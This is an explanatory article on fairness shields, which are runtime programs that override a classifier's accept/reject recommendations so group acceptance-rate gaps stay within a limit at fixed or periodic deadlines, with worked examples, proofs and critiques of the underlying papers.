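# Fairness shields for biased decision makers

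## What a fairness shield is and what problem it addresses

Banks, employers and courts use classifiers, which are programs that learn from past cases to recommend "accept" or "reject" for a new one. Algorithmic fairness is the study of how to keep such programs from favoring one group of people over another when the groups differ in a protected attribute such as gender, race or age. A fairness shield is a tool for doing this. It is a second program that either keeps or reverses each of the classifier's recommendations, so that after a fixed number of decisions the two groups' results differ by no more than a set amount.

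*Fairness Shields* (2024), a preprint from December 2024, introduced fairness shields. Filip Cano and Bettina Könighofer of Graz University of Technology wrote it with Thomas Henzinger and Konstantin Kueffner of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Kaushik Mallik of the IMDEA Software Institute. The preprint's appendices contain the proofs. The published version, *Fairness Shields* (2025), appeared in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

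### Fair on average, lopsided on the record

Much work on algorithmic fairness is about averages. It counts a classifier as fair if the two groups have the same chance of acceptance over all the people it might ever judge. Acceptance rates in an actual batch of decisions can still differ widely. Suppose an unbiased classifier accepts each applicant with probability one half, regardless of group, and judges 50 applicants from each of two groups. The acceptance rates differ by more than ten percentage points if one group gets at least six more acceptances than the other. Adding acceptances in the first group to rejections in the second gives a total that behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the gap exceeds ten points when this total is below 45 or above 55. The probability of that is 1 − Σ C(100, k)/2¹⁰⁰, with k running from 45 to 55, or about 27%. With 25 applicants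 per group it is 48%, and with 500 per group it is about 0.1%, so the acceptance rates do converge as the groups grow, but slowly.

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives a similar example for an advertising platform. Two companies bid the same amount, a fair coin decides whose ad each visitor sees, and the platform accepts any split between 40% and 60%. About 12% of 50-ad sequences and 3.5% of 100-ad sequences fall outside that range, according to the paper's binomial formula.

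A gap between groups that comes from luck can matter even if it isn't an injustice. Nobody in the coin-toss example was treated worse because of their group, but the people who check for bias have only the record, and 100 decisions by an unbiased classifier can look just like 100 decisions by a mildly biased one. Cano and colleagues point out that regulators usually assess fairness after a bounded time or at regular intervals, such as yearly or quarterly. For some purposes, the result itself matters, however it came about. A company that needs a balanced team isn't helped by a hiring process that would have balanced the team in the long run.

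The vocabulary for fairness on a finite record comes from *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023), a paper on decisions made in sequence. Its example is the delivery of 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One plan ships 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then does the same for country B; the other ships 10,000 a month to each. Both plans end with 40,000 doses in each country, but halfway through the first plan A has 40,000 and B has none, so whether that plan counts as fair depends on when one checks. In the paper's terms, periodic fairness is checked every p steps, and bounded fairness is checked at moments determined by some property of the process, for instance after each million doses.

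The shields paper uses narrower versions of both notions. Its bounded-horizon fairness has a single check after a fixed number of decisions, the horizon T, and its periodic fairness repeats the check every T decisions. Its requirement is also stricter, because a shield has to meet its limit on every run, meaning each actual sequence of people and the decisions on them. Alamdari and colleagues instead score a decision policy by its expected fairness, so a good run can make up for a bad one.

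### Three measures, counted on a run

The two groups are a and b. Over one run, let n(a) be the number of people from group a who turned up and acc(a) the number of them who got a final "accept", and likewise for b.

Demographic parity measures the difference between the acceptance rates of groups a and b, |acc(a)/n(a) − acc(b)/n(b)|. Disparate impact divides one rate by the other, so equal rates give a ratio of 1. Equal opportunity measures the same difference as demographic parity, but only among people whose true label is "1", such as borrowers who would repay. It is written |acc′(a)/n′(a) − acc′(b)/n′(b)|, where the primed counts cover only those people.

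The choice of fairness measure can decide whether a run passes. Suppose 27 of 50 people in group a are accepted and 20 of 50 in group b. The demographic-parity gap is 54% minus 40%, or 14 points. If 24 of the 30 qualified people in group a were accepted, against 18 of 25 in group b, the equal-opportunity gap is 80% minus 72%, or 8 points. With a limit of 10 points, this run would fail on demographic parity but pass on equal opportunity.

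If nobody from one group turns up, that group's rate is undefined. Cano and colleagues then set the gap to zero, so a run with no members of group b counts as perfectly fair. Disparate impact fits their framework awkwardly because a cap on the ratio, taken literally, would pass a run that accepted nobody from group a. They leave the measure out of their experiments. Equal opportunity requires each person's true label after the decision. A dataset supplies this label, but a bank rarely finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

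### What the shield receives and what it must do

At each step, the shield receives the person's group, the classifier's recommendation, and the cost of changing that recommendation. It also keeps a record of earlier steps. It receives no other information about the person, such as income, work experience or credit score. Those features have already gone into the classifier, and they reach the shield only through the recommendation and the cost. The shield's output is the final decision.

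The shield must keep the gap after T decisions at or below the bias threshold κ, the largest gap the operator will allow at the check, on every run that can occur. Many shields meet this requirement, including one that accepts everybody and so always has a gap of zero. Among the shields that respect κ, the designer therefore picks the one with the lowest expected total intervention cost. The total for a run is the sum of the costs cᵢ over the steps i where the final decision yᵢ differs from the recommendation rᵢ. The expected cost depends on the input distribution θ, which gives the assumed probabilities of the next person's group, recommendation and cost. A program computes the best shield in advance by working backward from the deadline.

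The paper's running example is a company hiring a customer service team in a country with two official languages, A and B. Company policy says the number of A speakers and B speakers may differ by at most 10% of the team's size. Candidates apply one at a time, a classifier screens them, and the company must decide on each before seeing the next. The penalty for reversing the classifier's decision is high for clearly good or clearly bad candidates and low for borderline ones.

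Cano and colleagues describe this policy as a version of demographic parity, but it doesn't meet the definition above. If 80 speakers of A and 20 speakers of B apply and the classifier recommends a quarter of each, the acceptance rates are equal, but the team has 20 speakers of A and 5 of B, a difference of 60% of its size. To keep a team of 25 within the policy, the company would have to hire 13 speakers of one language and 12 of the other. Hiring 13 speakers of A and 12 of B would mean accepting 16% of the first group and 60% of the second. They also mention comparing acceptance rates within each language, which suits a country where one language is more common. They classify this alternative as equal opportunity, but by the formulas in their table it is demographic parity.

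Suppose the company now adopts the acceptance-rate rule, with κ set to ten points and a horizon of 100 candidates. After 99 candidates, it has hired 29 of 50 speakers of A (58%) and 23 of 49 speakers of B (47%). If the last candidate speaks B, the gap would be 12 points after a rejection and exactly 10 after a hire. If the last candidate speaks A, the gap would be 11.9 points after a hire and 9.9 after a rejection. The shield therefore hires a B speaker and rejects an A speaker, regardless of the classifier's recommendation or the cost of overriding it.

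### Safety shields, fairness monitors and fixes before deployment

The word "shield" comes from work on safe machine learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) dealt with agents that learn by trial and error and may do something dangerous in the process. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects the agent's choice only if it is unsafe. Könighofer is also an author of that paper, and the paper credits the basic idea of attaching a shield to a running system to earlier work by Bloem and others. Unlike a simple filter, such a shield plans ahead. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must rule out every state from which going over is unavoidable. A fairness shield plans ahead for a deadline in the same way. It must avoid any tally from which an unlucky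 order of arrivals would make it impossible to meet the limit in time.

There is a difference, though, that I think the shared name hides.

A safety shield corrects individual actions that are unsafe in themselves, but demographic parity compares acceptance rates between groups, so no single rejection violates it. Overriding the decision about any one of several people would close the same gap in acceptance rates, and a fairness shield chooses among them based on intervention costs.

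Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik built fairness monitors before they worked on shields. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that follows a bank's loans one by one and, after each, updates an estimate of how far apart the two groups' average credit scores have drifted. It needs no access to the bank's lending rule, so an outside watchdog could run it. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) calls its monitors passive because they can only raise warnings, and contrasts them with shields, which alter decisions. It adds that shields require precise knowledge of the input distribution. According to the original shields paper, however, a poor estimate of that distribution makes the overrides more disruptive than necessary, but the fairness guarantee still holds.

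Developers apply the more common remedies once, before deployment. They clean the training data of historical bias, change the training procedure, or adjust the finished model's outputs. Each of these can remove real bias and is worth doing with or without a shield. But the classifier still doesn't take its earlier decisions into account. It would treat the same applicant identically whether they came first or hundredth, so chance can still skew a short run of its decisions, as it can with coin tosses.

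### Equal applicants, unequal results

The main objection to fairness shields is that they can treat equally qualified people differently. In the example above, a hundredth candidate who speaks B gets the job, while one with the same qualifications who speaks A does not. The order of candidates also matters, because an equally qualified speaker of A one place earlier could have been hired.

This objection reflects a view known as individual fairness, and *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) is its classic statement. The definition uses a measure of how different two people are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their chances of acceptance may differ by at most that amount. Parity between groups does not guarantee this, and the paper gives examples where parity holds but individuals are still treated blatantly unfairly. In one, a firm meets its quota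 by deliberately picking unqualified members of a minority, then later cites their poor results to justify discrimination. A shield can make the same selection by accident. In the experiments by Cano and colleagues, every override has the same cost, so the shield does not favor the stronger of two rejected candidates. Costs that rise with the classifier's confidence would push overrides toward borderline cases, but Cano and colleagues leave those to future work.

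Random arrival order would answer part of the objection. Dwork and colleagues compare applicants' chances, not their outcomes, and two speakers of B with the same recommendation and cost would have the same chance before anyone knows their places in line. This defense doesn't work for applicants who speak different languages, because there the similarity rule conflicts with group parity itself. Where the groups differ in qualifications, Dwork and colleagues accept that imposing parity amounts to preferential treatment. They propose a compromise that enforces parity, keeps the similarity rule within each group and relaxes it between groups.

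A shield for individual fairness could not reuse the design of a group fairness shield unchanged. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that raises an alarm when two similar people in the same run get different decisions, and lists the earlier cases for a human expert to examine. This monitor has to store every past decision, while monitoring group fairness takes only a few counters. Later decisions also cannot remove such a pair from the record, though they can close a gap in acceptance rates between groups.

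Gentler interventions might reduce the harm. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, an overview of the field, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) call flipping decisions the more aggressive form of enforcement. They suggest flipping decisions only with a small probability, or setting a separate acceptance threshold for each group. Separate thresholds would at least preserve the ranking within a group, but they need the applicant's score, which a fairness shield never receives.

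The original paper also proposes a less powerful role for the shield. When a human expert makes the decision with a classifier's advice, the shield can act as a "fairness filter" that corrects the advice before the expert reads it. The expert can then look at the applicant's whole file and reject a correction that makes no sense. This partly answers the objection, but it gives up the hard limit, because the recorded gap depends on the expert's final decisions, which can differ from the filtered advice.

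## What is proved for one fixed deadline

For a single deadline, Cano and colleagues prove that their finite-horizon shield (FinHzn) ends every run with a gap of at most κ, and that no other shield with this property has a lower expected intervention cost under the input distribution θ. They also prove that the shield can be computed in time polynomial in the horizon T.

### Working backward from the deadline

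A program computes a number v in advance for every record of decisions the shield could face. The number v is the lowest expected cost of the remaining overrides, given that record and the requirement that the run end within the limit.

At the deadline, v is 0 if the gap is at most κ, because no further intervention is needed. If the gap is larger, v is infinite, because it is too late for any intervention to reduce the gap.

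From there the program steps back one decision at a time. Suppose it already has v for every record of 50 decisions and wants v for a record of 49. The next person's group, recommendation r and override cost c form an input x, which has probability θ(x). Keeping r costs nothing now and leads to one record of 50 decisions. Overriding r costs c and leads to another. The program takes whichever total is smaller and averages over all possible inputs:

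v(record) = Σ θ(x) · min{ v(record with r kept), c + v(record with r overridden) }

In operation, the shield looks up the same two totals for the person who has arrived and makes the decision with the lower total. The paper's one-line formula for this choice leaves out the current cost c, but the recursion and its proof include it. The proof that this rule is optimal splits the expected cost of any shield into the cost of the current decision and the expected cost of everything after it. The current decision affects the later cost only through the record it leaves, so the best choice at each step is the one with the smallest sum.

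### The last two of fifty candidates

The AAAI version of the paper has an example that the preprint lacks. The company with two official languages is screening 50 candidates, and the acceptance rates of A speakers and B speakers may differ by at most 20 percentage points after the last one. After 48 candidates, it has accepted 12 of 24 A speakers and 17 of 24 B speakers, a gap of 20.8 points. This is not yet a violation, because the limit applies only at the deadline. Candidate 49 speaks B, and the classifier recommends acceptance.

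Cano and colleagues describe the shield's choice for candidate 49. If the shield accepts this candidate, it must then accept candidate 50 if that person speaks A and reject them if they speak B, whatever the classifier recommends. If it rejects candidate 49, it incurs c now but can make either decision on candidate 50.

Suppose that every future override costs 1 and that the four possible inputs (an A or a B speaker, recommended for acceptance or rejection) are equally likely. After an acceptance, the classifier's last recommendation will need overriding half the time, so the expected future cost is 0.5. After a rejection, it is 0. The shield therefore overrides the classifier only if c is below 0.5. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), the doctoral thesis of the shields paper's first author, explains the example more fully in similar terms, noting that a shield might accept an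 exceptional candidate and risk a costly override later, but reject a borderline one when the cost of doing so is small.

The same arithmetic covers the cases in which candidate 49 speaks A.

| Final decision on candidate 49 | Gap afterward | What the limit requires for candidate 50 | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a B speaker | 22.0 points | Accept an A speaker, reject a B speaker | 0.5 |
| Reject a B speaker | 18.0 points | Nothing | 0 |
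| Accept an A speaker | 18.8 points | Accept an A speaker | 0.25 |
| Reject an A speaker | 22.8 points | Reject a B speaker; with an A speaker, no decision works | ∞ |

In the last row, rejecting the A speaker in place 49 leaves the company with 12 of 25 A speakers accepted. If the final candidate speaks B, the gap can still be exactly 20 points, which is within the limit. If the final candidate speaks A, the gap will exceed the limit, at 20.8 points after an acceptance and 24.7 after a rejection. The one-in-two chance of this is enough to make v infinite, so the shield must accept an A speaker in place 49, however large the penalty for intervening.

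Applying the recursion once more gives v for the record of 48. For a B speaker, a recommendation to accept contributes 0.5 (the shield keeps it if c is 1), and a recommendation to reject contributes 0. For an A speaker, a recommendation to accept contributes 0.25, and a recommendation to reject contributes 1 + 0.25. The average of these four values is 0.5, which is v.

Two of the allowed endings in this example have a gap of exactly 20 points, so it matters whether the gap may equal the limit κ. The example requires a gap strictly below κ, while the paper's definition allows a gap of at most κ. Only the definition is consistent with the rest of the example. Under the strict version, accepting the B speaker in place 49 would leave no legal decision for an A speaker in place 50, so the shield would have to reject the B speaker whatever the intervention cost.

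### Why every run meets the limit

If v is finite for the current record, the infinite values ensure that the gap will be within κ at the deadline. An average in which every term has a positive weight is finite only if every term is finite. So for every input that can come next, at least one of the two decisions leads to a record where v is also finite. The shield picks the decision with the smaller total, so v stays finite at every step up to the deadline. The only finite value there is 0, and v is 0 only if the gap is within κ.

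This argument has to start from a finite value, and the shield that accepts everybody provides one. Over 100 decisions at a cost of 1 each, its total cost is at most 100, so the best shield's cost is also at most 100.

A very large finite penalty would not guarantee that every run meets the limit. Suppose the penalty were 1,000 for missing the limit and 1 for an override. If skipping the override carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of missing the limit, the expected penalty for skipping would be 0.1. The policy with the lowest expected penalty would therefore take the risk, and it would meet the limit on nearly every run but not all.

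The argument does not rely on people arriving at random. Someone who arranged the queue to cause trouble could increase the number of overrides but could not push the final gap past κ. Only the claim about lowest expected cost depends on θ being right.

### Tallies instead of histories

Computing v as described so far would be impractical. With two groups, two recommendations, one possible cost and two final decisions, each step can go 8 ways, so a run of 100 decisions can go 8¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

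Most of those runs differ in ways that don't affect v. The demographic-parity gap depends only on four counts, the arrivals and acceptances in each group. Two records with the same counts have the same gap now and after any identical continuation. They therefore have the same v, which the program needs to compute only once. The cost of past overrides doesn't need a counter, because it doesn't affect which decision minimizes the remaining cost.

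The number of tallies is modest. Each person so far is an accepted or rejected member of group a or group b, so a tally consists of four whole numbers that add up to at most T. There are C(T + 4, 4) such tallies, or 4,598,126 for T = 100. The program makes four comparisons per tally, one for each input, for a total of about 18 million. Doubling the horizon to 200 would square the number of runs, but it increases the number of tallies only about 15 times, to about 70 million.

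In general, the time and memory needed are at most proportional to the number of tallies times the number of possible inputs (Theorem 1 of Cano and colleagues). When the fairness measure uses p counters, this is of order T^p times the number of inputs. Without merging, the work grows with the number of possible runs, which is exponential in T.

The same five people had published the idea earlier that year in *Abstraction-Based Decision Making for Statistical Properties* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024). That paper studies how to make decisions one at a time to earn the most reward while always meeting a constraint at the end. The problem is PSPACE-hard when the constraint can depend on the whole history in any way, so no efficient method is known. The paper gives the first polynomial-time algorithms for constraints that depend on only a few statistics of the history. These algorithms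 give a broken constraint a value of minus infinity because they maximize a reward instead of minimizing a cost.

The statistic must be updatable without looking back at earlier inputs. An average can't be updated this way. In the paper's coin-toss example, where 1 means heads, the sequences 10 and 1010 both average 1/2, but after two more heads the averages are 3/4 and 2/3. Acceptance rates are also averages, so a fairness shield must store the counts behind them. Storing only the current gap between the rates would lose even more information than storing the rates.

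The experiments in that paper show how much memory merging saves. They involve a server that two clients bid to use, such as a website selling ad space. In one version, the server must accept nearly equal numbers of requests from each client by the deadline, much as a fairness shield would require. On all three test problems, the method without merging filled 200 gigabytes of memory before the horizon reached 10. With merging, the horizon passed 400 on every problem and reached 60,000 for the balanced server. Over 100 simulated runs, the balanced server always kept within its limit and earned 10,719 on average, against 10,723 for a server that took the highest bid. Balancing reduced earnings very little there, but the loss depends on how the two clients bid and would have been large if one client had always offered less.

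Equal opportunity needs more counters than demographic parity. It counts only qualified people, so its four counts don't add up to the number of decisions made, and the program needs a fifth counter, for unqualified people, to work out how many decisions remain before the deadline. The main text of the shields paper therefore gives p as 5. The appendix gives 6, adding a counter for the latest decision while the shield waits for that person's true label. This sixth counter takes only a few values whatever the horizon, so the growth is still of order T⁵. For the horizon of 75 that Cano and colleagues used, the first five counters alone allow about 24 million combinations.

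### What the shield has to know in advance

The preprint claims that a wrong θ worsens only the cost. The AAAI version adds the condition that the assumed and true distributions must have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to exactly the same inputs.

When that condition holds, errors don't compromise fairness. In the 48-candidate example, suppose overrides on the last candidate actually cost 0.5 on average instead of 1. Accepting the B speaker then has an expected future cost of 0.25. A shield that still assumes 1 would reject that candidate at a cost of 0.4, which is 0.15 more than the expected cost of accepting, but the final gap would still be within 20 points.

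The guarantee can fail when the condition does not hold, because an input with probability zero does not affect the expected cost, even if it leads to an infinite cost. Take the same 48 candidates and suppose θ wrongly assigns probability zero to any more A speakers. Candidate 49 speaks A, with a recommendation to reject and an override cost of 1. With only B speakers expected after that, the expected cost is 0.5 for keeping the rejection and 1 for overriding it, so the shield keeps it. If candidate 50 also speaks A, the company misses the limit whichever decision it makes.

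For demographic parity, the recursion works under a weaker condition than the paper's. The shield can accept or reject anyone, whatever the recommendation, and every override has a finite cost, so whether v is finite depends only on which groups can still appear. It is enough for θ to give each of those groups a nonzero probability, even if θ is wrong about every recommendation and every cost. Cano and colleagues used a θ about that crude in the preprint's experiments, setting every cost to 1 and treating both recommendations as equally likely without using the classifier.

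The guarantee also requires the run to have exactly T decisions. If the company in the example stopped hiring after 48 candidates, the gap would be 20.8 points, even though the shield had worked correctly. This is a problem for the quarterly and yearly checks that motivate the work, because a bank doesn't know in January how many people will apply for loans by the end of March.

### When one group hardly appears

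The guarantee always holds for demographic parity, but on some runs the shield can keep it only by ignoring the classifier almost completely. Cano and colleagues give an extreme case. Let κ be smaller than 1/T, and let the first T − 1 people all come from group a. If the last person comes from group b, that group's acceptance rate will be either 0% or 100%. Group a's rate must then be within κ of one of these, and with so small a κ this means that the shield must have accepted everybody in group a or nobody. It has to do this before it knows whether anyone from group b will come. (If nobody does, the gap counts as zero and the precaution was for nothing.)

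Larger limits reduce the problem but do not remove it. With κ = 0.1 and a run of 100 that includes exactly one member of group b, the shield must accept at most 9 or at least 90 of the other 99. If the classifier recommends accepting half of them, the shield must override about 40 recommendations.

Such lopsided runs aren't rare in one of the paper's four datasets, although the paper calls them rare in most applications. In that dataset, Bank Marketing, the smaller age group makes up 2.59% of the people. If people arrive at random, the chance that a run of 100 contains exactly one of them is 100 × 0.0259 × 0.9741⁹⁹, or about 19%. The damage there is probably limited, because only 11% of the people have the favorable label, and a classifier that rejects nearly everyone is already close to what the shield must enforce. The damage would be greater for a lender that approved half its applicants.

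### Equal opportunity at every step

The limit κ is harsher under equal opportunity, where it applies after every decision even though it is officially set only for the deadline. Cano and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their recursion. Under demographic parity, each new person changes some group's acceptance rate, so a gap above κ can be temporary, as it was after 48 candidates. Under equal opportunity, an unqualified person does not change the gap, so if everyone still to come is unqualified, the current gap will be the final one. This has a positive probability, however small, so v is infinite for any record whose gap exceeds κ.

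Early in a run, this leaves the shield almost no freedom. Let κ be 0.1 and suppose the shield has accepted every qualified person so far. Rejecting one would lower that group's rate from 100% to (n − 1)/n, where n is the group's number of qualified people including this one. The gap would be 1/n, which is within the limit only if n is at least 10. This holds even if the other group has had no qualified members yet, because its first one will bring a rate of 0% or 100%, and a rate of, say, 5 out of 6 is more than 0.1 from both. The shield also has to decide before it learns the person's true label, so it must treat anyone who might be qualified as if they were. Once someone proves to be qualified, the shield must therefore give everyone the same decision it gave that person, until one group has nine qualified members on record.

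Most of a run may pass before the shield can make an exception. In the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income and gender is the protected attribute, about 21 of every 100 people are qualified members of the larger group. Collecting nine of them takes about 43 people on average, in a run of 75. With κ = 0.05, the strictest limit in the experiments, the shield would need 19 qualified members of one group before it could make an exception, but a typical run has only about 16 in the larger group. On such a run, the shield would accept everyone who might be qualified or reject them all, and the classifier's recommendations would hardly matter.

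## What is proved for repeated deadlines

A finite-horizon shield meets one deadline, but a regulator may check every quarter. Cano and colleagues define periodic fairness as keeping the gap within κ at checks after T, 2T, 3T decisions and so on, where each check covers all decisions since the start. The gap may exceed κ between checks. Cano and colleagues offer three shields, Static-Fair, Static-BW and Dynamic, and prove that each passes every check under a condition on the arrivals from the two groups. In the abstract of the AAAI version, they write that the three algorithms guarantee fairness periodically, but they don't mention the conditions.

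The theorems apply to bias measures that are differences of ratios. Each group's score must be one count divided by another, and the bias must be the absolute difference between the two scores. The counts from two periods must also sum to the counts for the combined period. Demographic parity and equal opportunity qualify, but disparate impact does not, because it is a quotient of two rates.

### Why fair periods can add up to an unfair record

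Running the finite-horizon shield afresh in each period can produce outcomes that are fair in every period but unfair overall. Suppose that in the first period one person from group a and T − 1 people from group b arrive, and all are rejected. In the second period T − 1 people from a and one from b arrive, and all are accepted. (The preprint misprints the counts for the second period, and Cano Córdoba corrects them in the thesis.) The gap in acceptance rates is zero in each period. Over both periods, each group has T members, of whom T − 1 from a and one from b were accepted, so the combined gap is 1 − 2/T, which is 0.96 when T is 50.

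This is a case of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association between two variables that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. Here the subpopulations are the periods, and group and acceptance are unrelated within each period but almost perfectly related overall.

The paradox also arises with less extreme periods. Suppose a lender approves 30% of each group in a lean quarter and 60% of each in a good one. If 10 people from group a and 40 from group b apply in the lean quarter, and 40 from a and 10 from b in the good one, the lender approves 27 of 50 from a and 18 of 50 from b, an overall gap of 18 percentage points even though neither quarter had a gap. Cano and colleagues also construct periods with small gaps that combine into a large one. With T = 50, accepting 1 of 10 from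 a and 1 of 40 from b in the first period, then 39 of 40 from a and 9 of 10 from b in the second, gives a gap of 7.5 points in each period and 60 points overall.

A group's overall acceptance rate is the average of its rates in each period, weighted by how many of its members came in that period. In the lender's case, most of group a came when approval was easy and most of group b when it was hard. The gap could open only because both the acceptance level and the mix of groups changed. Static-Fair prevents such a gap when the mix stays the same, Static-BW holds the acceptance level steady, and Dynamic tracks the combined record.

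### Static-Fair

A Static-Fair shield reuses a single finite-horizon shield for each period of T people, resetting its counters to zero after each check. For demographic parity, this guarantees, without any further condition, that each period taken alone ends with a gap of at most κ.

The combined record is also within κ if the two groups have equal numbers of members in every period (Theorem 2). Each period then has T/2 people from each group, so a gap of at most κ means that the groups' acceptances differ by at most κT/2. After m periods they differ by at most mκT/2, and each group has mT/2 members, so the combined gap is at most κ. For example, with T = 50 and κ = 0.1, acceptances can differ by at most 2 in a period. After ten periods they differ by at most 20, out of 250 people in each group.

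In the thesis, Cano Córdoba proves the same result under a different condition. Each group's size must stay the same from period to period, but the two sizes may differ, for example 10 people from a and 40 from b in every period. Both results follow from a slightly more general rule that the ratio between the group sizes must stay the same in every period. Each period then has the same weight in both groups' overall rates, so the combined gap cannot exceed the largest gap in any single period.

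People who arrive at random will almost never satisfy this condition. If both groups are equally common and T is 50, the chance of an exact 25–25 split is about 11% in one period and about 3 in 10 billion in ten periods in a row.

Cano and colleagues show that even when the two groups are nearly equal in size in each period, the combined gap can exceed κ although no single period's gap does. For example, in the first of two 49-person periods, the shield accepts 13 of 25 people from a and 12 of 24 from b. In the second, it accepts 12 of 24 from a and 12 of 25 from b. Each period has a gap of exactly 1/50, or 2 percentage points. The combined rates are 25/49 and 24/49, a gap of 1/49, or about 2.04 points. With κ set to 0.02, both periods therefore meet the limit, but the combined record exceeds it. In general, for periods of 2n + 1 people with n even, the construction gives a gap of 1/(2n +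 2) in each period and a combined gap of 1/(2n + 1).

They call their condition tight on these grounds, but the violation is tiny. Other near-balanced runs can do slightly worse. If every period has 25 people from one group and 24 from the other, the combined gap can exceed κ by at most 1/49, about 2 percentage points, even when the shield accepts hardly anyone in one period and nearly everyone in the next. Static-Fair can therefore exceed κ by a large amount only when the mix of groups varies widely between periods, as it did for the lender.

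### Static-BW

BW stands for "bounded welfare", where a group's welfare is its acceptance rate or, for equal opportunity, the acceptance rate of its qualified members. The designer chooses a band of rates no wider than κ, such as 40% to 50% when κ is 0.1. The shield must keep both groups' rates inside that band in every period. Like Static-Fair, the shield is computed once and starts again from zero after each check.

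If both groups' rates stay within the same band in every period, their overall rates stay within it too. For example, if a group's rate was 42% in one period and 48% in another, its combined rate is between the two, however many people came in each. The two groups' overall rates therefore differ by at most κ, the width of the band. Limiting only the gap between the groups in each period does not guarantee that the overall gap stays within that limit.

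A small group may have no possible rate inside the band. A group of two can only have a rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, so no decision can put its rate between 20% and 40%. If the band is as wide as κ allows, Cano and colleagues therefore require each group to have at least 1/κ members, rounded up, in every period. The combined gap is then at most κ at every check (Theorem 4).

The proof that a suitable shield exists uses a simple example. After n members of a group have come, this shield has accepted 40% of n, rounded up, which means 4 of the first 10, 5 of the first 11, 5 of the first 12 and 6 of the first 13. The target never rises by more than one when a new person arrives, so a single decision is always enough to meet it. Rounding up adds less than one acceptance, which raises the acceptance rate by less than 1/n, so the rate cannot go above 50% once n is at least 10. The actual Static-BW shield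 meets the same requirement at the lowest expected cost, using the recursion for a single deadline with a different test at the end.

Whether the condition is realistic depends on the size of the smaller group. If people arrive at random and the smaller group makes up a share p of them, the chance that a period contains at least N members of each group is

Σ C(T, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, with k running from N to T − N.

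For T = 50 and κ = 0.1, N is 10. In the Adult dataset, where the smaller gender group makes up 32.5% of the people, the chance that a period includes at least ten members of that group is about 98.3%. In Bank Marketing, where the minority makes up 2.59%, the chance is about 5 in 10 million. Even in a period of 386 people, which would include ten members of that minority on average, the condition would hold only a little more than half the time.

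The theorem requires the condition to hold in every period. If the chance of that is 98.3% in one period, it falls to about 84% over ten periods and about 50% over forty. The condition is even harder to meet for equal opportunity. In the Adult dataset, a period of 50 contains about two qualified members of the smaller group, but the theorem requires ten.

The band also makes the shield intervene when there is no bias to correct. If the classifier recommends 25% of each group, the gap is zero, but a band from 40% to 50% still forces the shield to accept many more people from both. A well-placed band reduces this problem, but the best position can change when the quality of applicants changes. The band has the benefit of limiting disparate impact, though this is not part of the theorem. Any two rates between 40% and 50% have a ratio of at least 0.8.

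### Dynamic

For a Dynamic shield, a program computes a new finite-horizon shield at the start of each period. The new shield's final test checks the gap over the entire record, including earlier periods. The recursion is otherwise the same as for a single deadline.

Cano Córdoba gives an example with κ = 0.2 and periods of 1,000 decisions. In the first period, the acceptance rate was 50% for group A and 35% for group B. In the second, a Dynamic shield would allow 50% for A and 72% for B, a gap of 22 points that a Static-Fair shield would not permit. But if the groups arrive in equal numbers throughout, B's combined rate is 53.5%, only 3.5 points above A's. The Dynamic shield allows B to catch up but doesn't require it, so it would not intervene if the classifier kept recommending 50% and 35%.

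The same freedom can work against a group. Suppose κ is 0.1, each period has 25 people from each group, and the combined gap is zero after nine periods. In the tenth, the shield could accept all 25 people from one group and none from the other. Each group would then have 250 members in total, and the extra 25 acceptances would make a combined gap of exactly 10 points, which passes. Periodic fairness permits this because it limits only the gap accumulated since the start, even though an auditor who examined the tenth period alone would find a gap of 100 points, the largest possible.

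Cano and colleagues illustrate periodic fairness with a personnel department that needs a fair distribution of employees over each quarter and also at the yearly review. Static-Fair unconditionally guarantees that each quarter is fair on its own, but the full year may still be unfair. Dynamic can keep the cumulative record fair at the end of each quarter, but it doesn't ensure that each quarter is fair on its own.

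### When the past leaves no safe choice

Dynamic shields need a condition because some records that pass one check make the next one impossible to guarantee. Suppose T is 100 and the record shows 1 of 2 people accepted from group a and 49 of 98 from group b, a gap of zero. The next 99 people all come from b. If the last person does too, a's rate stays at 50%, and with κ = 0.05, b's rate must be between 45% and 55%. If the last person comes from a, a's rate becomes either 33% or 67%, and b's rate must be below 39% or above 61%. One decision cannot move b's rate from one range to the other, so the shield cannot guarantee the next check without knowing the last person's group in advance.

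Cano and colleagues print this example with κ = 0.1, but it doesn't work at that value because a shield could hold b's rate near 42%, which is within 10 points of both 50% and 33%.

A shield in place from the start would never have reached this record, even with κ = 0.05. In the first period, it already has to allow for a final arrival from either group, and every record one decision short of this one fails this requirement. The example is more relevant to a shield added after a system has made 100 decisions without one.

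The condition that rules out such dead ends concerns the counts at the next check. Let g be the gap at the last check, and let n(a) and n(b) be the numbers of people from each group on the whole record when the next check comes. The condition is

1/n(a) + 1/n(b) ≤ κ + g

for every possible sequence of arrivals in between. If it holds at the start of each period, the shield passes every check (Theorem 5).

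The proof again describes a simple shield. Suppose group a has the higher acceptance rate. The shield accepts new members of a at a's existing rate, rounding the number of acceptances down, and new members of b at b's existing rate, rounding up. Group a's rate cannot rise and group b's cannot fall, so a's lead cannot grow. Rounding might reverse the gap, but it moves the two rates by less than 1/n(a) and 1/n(b). The gap has room to shrink by its existing size, g, and then grow by κ in the other direction, so a larger g makes the condition easier to meet.

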